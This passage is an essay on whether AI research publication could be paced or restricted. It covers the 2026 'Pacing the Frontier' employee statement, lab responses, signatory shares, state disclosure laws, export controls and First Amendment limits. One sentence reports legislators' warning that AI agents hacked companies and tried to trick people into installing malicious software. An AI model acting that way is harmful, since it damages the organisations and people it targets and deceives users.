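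On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies warned in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They wrote that society may need a way to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

The signatories asked only that the US government back international work on ways, both technical and political, to control how fast automated AI research advances. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. The statement doesn't mention publication, conferences or journals. Its only reference to releases is about existing work to monitor new frontier models.

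It is therefore not evidence that lab employees would support a publication rule. A signer could think all research should stay public, perhaps because governments can't pace work they don't know about, or could want much more secrecy.

The companies' support was conditional. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI at some point if progress became fast enough, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that its research pointed to the need for such tools. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that Meta declined to comment and that Google had not yet replied. None of these responses included a promise to withhold a paper or method.

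In June, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. By September 12, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace for their models, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. If they do slow down, they will restrain the research that is hardest for venues to restrict. But labs could slow development and still publish everything or nothing, so a venue's rule would still depend on separate commitments about papers.

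Signatures were unevenly spread. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the day of publication.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, since LinkedIn also lists people in sales, law and other departments. Many signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. But xAI was conspicuously missing, as thezvi noted, so employee pressure can't do much there.

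The letter's most important effect may be on what researchers believe about one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. If Bicchieri is right that norms depend on what people expect of each other, hundreds of public signatures could make restraint easier. Geoff Penington of OpenAI commented that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now rather wished it were harder. A researcher who felt that way might hesitate to publish the half-cost method. Still, signing a request to the government is a much smaller sacrifice for an employee than withholding a result that would make them well known.

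### Laws that require disclosure

Recent laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get permission before publishing a research paper.

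In September the sponsors of three such state laws warned about AI agents that had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Their statement, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), focuses on how the most powerful systems behave, not on what researchers write about them. A law requiring audits would serve the same purpose, since an auditor could examine how a company trains and tests its models whether or not it ever published a paper.

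These laws apply to companies that no conference can penalise, and their requirements could give a safety panel better information. But they would not help a venue keep the half-cost paper private. The EU's AI Act would not help either, because it exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

### Laws that would restrict publication

US export controls can require a licence to send certain technology abroad, or to share it with a foreign citizen inside the country. But the Export Administration Regulations (section 734.7) exclude most published technology, including anything posted on a public website. They also allow an author who intends to make a manuscript public to send it to foreign co-authors, editors, reviewers or conference organisers.

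A second exemption, in section 734.8, covers "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It applies only while the researchers are free to publish, so they can lose it if they accept limits for commercial or national security reasons. A conference that asked authors to keep a method private could create a legal problem for them, at least if the method were on the government's control list. It is unclear whether a short safety hold would count as such a limit.

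The US government came closest to controlling advanced AI models themselves in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some models. The rule exempted published weights. In May 2025, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

Congress could remove these exemptions, but it would then face First Amendment challenges. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

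Courts have occasionally blocked the publication of technical information. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government could point to a specific law on nuclear weapons secrets and to an extreme danger, but it dropped the case after others published similar information. A paper with working instructions for a biological weapon might meet a comparable standard, but the half-cost paper almost certainly would not.

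Computer code gets some protection too. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had challenged a requirement to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The ruling never became binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code but does not rule out all regulation of it.

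Public funders also face limits. In 1991 a federal court struck down a clause in a government research contract that would have required Stanford to get approval before publishing preliminary findings on an artificial heart. An ESR-style review is easier to defend because a private university runs it and it happens before the research begins. A public agency that used the same process to approve papers would have a much weaker legal case.

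The First Amendment restrains the government, not private organisations, so NeurIPS can refuse papers that Congress could not ban. But the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that the government may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on its behalf, so officials can't threaten a conference into refusing papers for them. A venue that wanted government support would have to stay clearly free to refuse the government's requests.

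### Objections and replies

Funder review can restrict academic freedom more than a conference rule, because it can stop researchers from studying a question at all. It can also change what people write even when no one is refused money. *Science under threat* (2026) finds that economists sharply reduced their use of certain words after the release of a US government list of banned words. The study used working papers, which economists circulate before peer review, so it measured the economists' caution rather than journals' decisions. A vague list of dangerous AI topics could have a similar effect on researchers whose work is harmless.

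Supporters can reply that the Stanford panel usually asks for changes instead of stopping projects, and that researchers were willing to use it again. This is a good defense of a narrow rule against misuse, but it is less convincing for a rule meant to slow progress, because a panel can't fix a project when the only objection is that it might succeed.

Others object that these measures would favour the leading companies, which depend much less on grants and publications. Confidential reporting might also give these companies early access to other people's findings, because the companies would help build the defences. Just before *Pacing the Frontier* came out, another group published a letter defending open models and the tradition of building on existing technology. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed it, although the company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight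 models.

Governments could reduce the advantage by placing the heaviest duties on the largest developers, as California does, and by stopping companies from using reports commercially. I think these measures would work reasonably well for reporting and audits. They would work badly for a publication ban, because it would not apply to methods the largest developers keep private.

International division is harder to avoid. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort but addressed its request to Washington, and many Chinese researchers already distrust American rules after the NeurIPS sanctions dispute. A process like the climate panel's, with experts from many countries and a public record of dissent, would have a better chance of producing a list that both sides accepted. National export controls would deepen the division. If a method lost its exemption, a conference might need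 a licence to send a paper describing it to a reviewer in Beijing.
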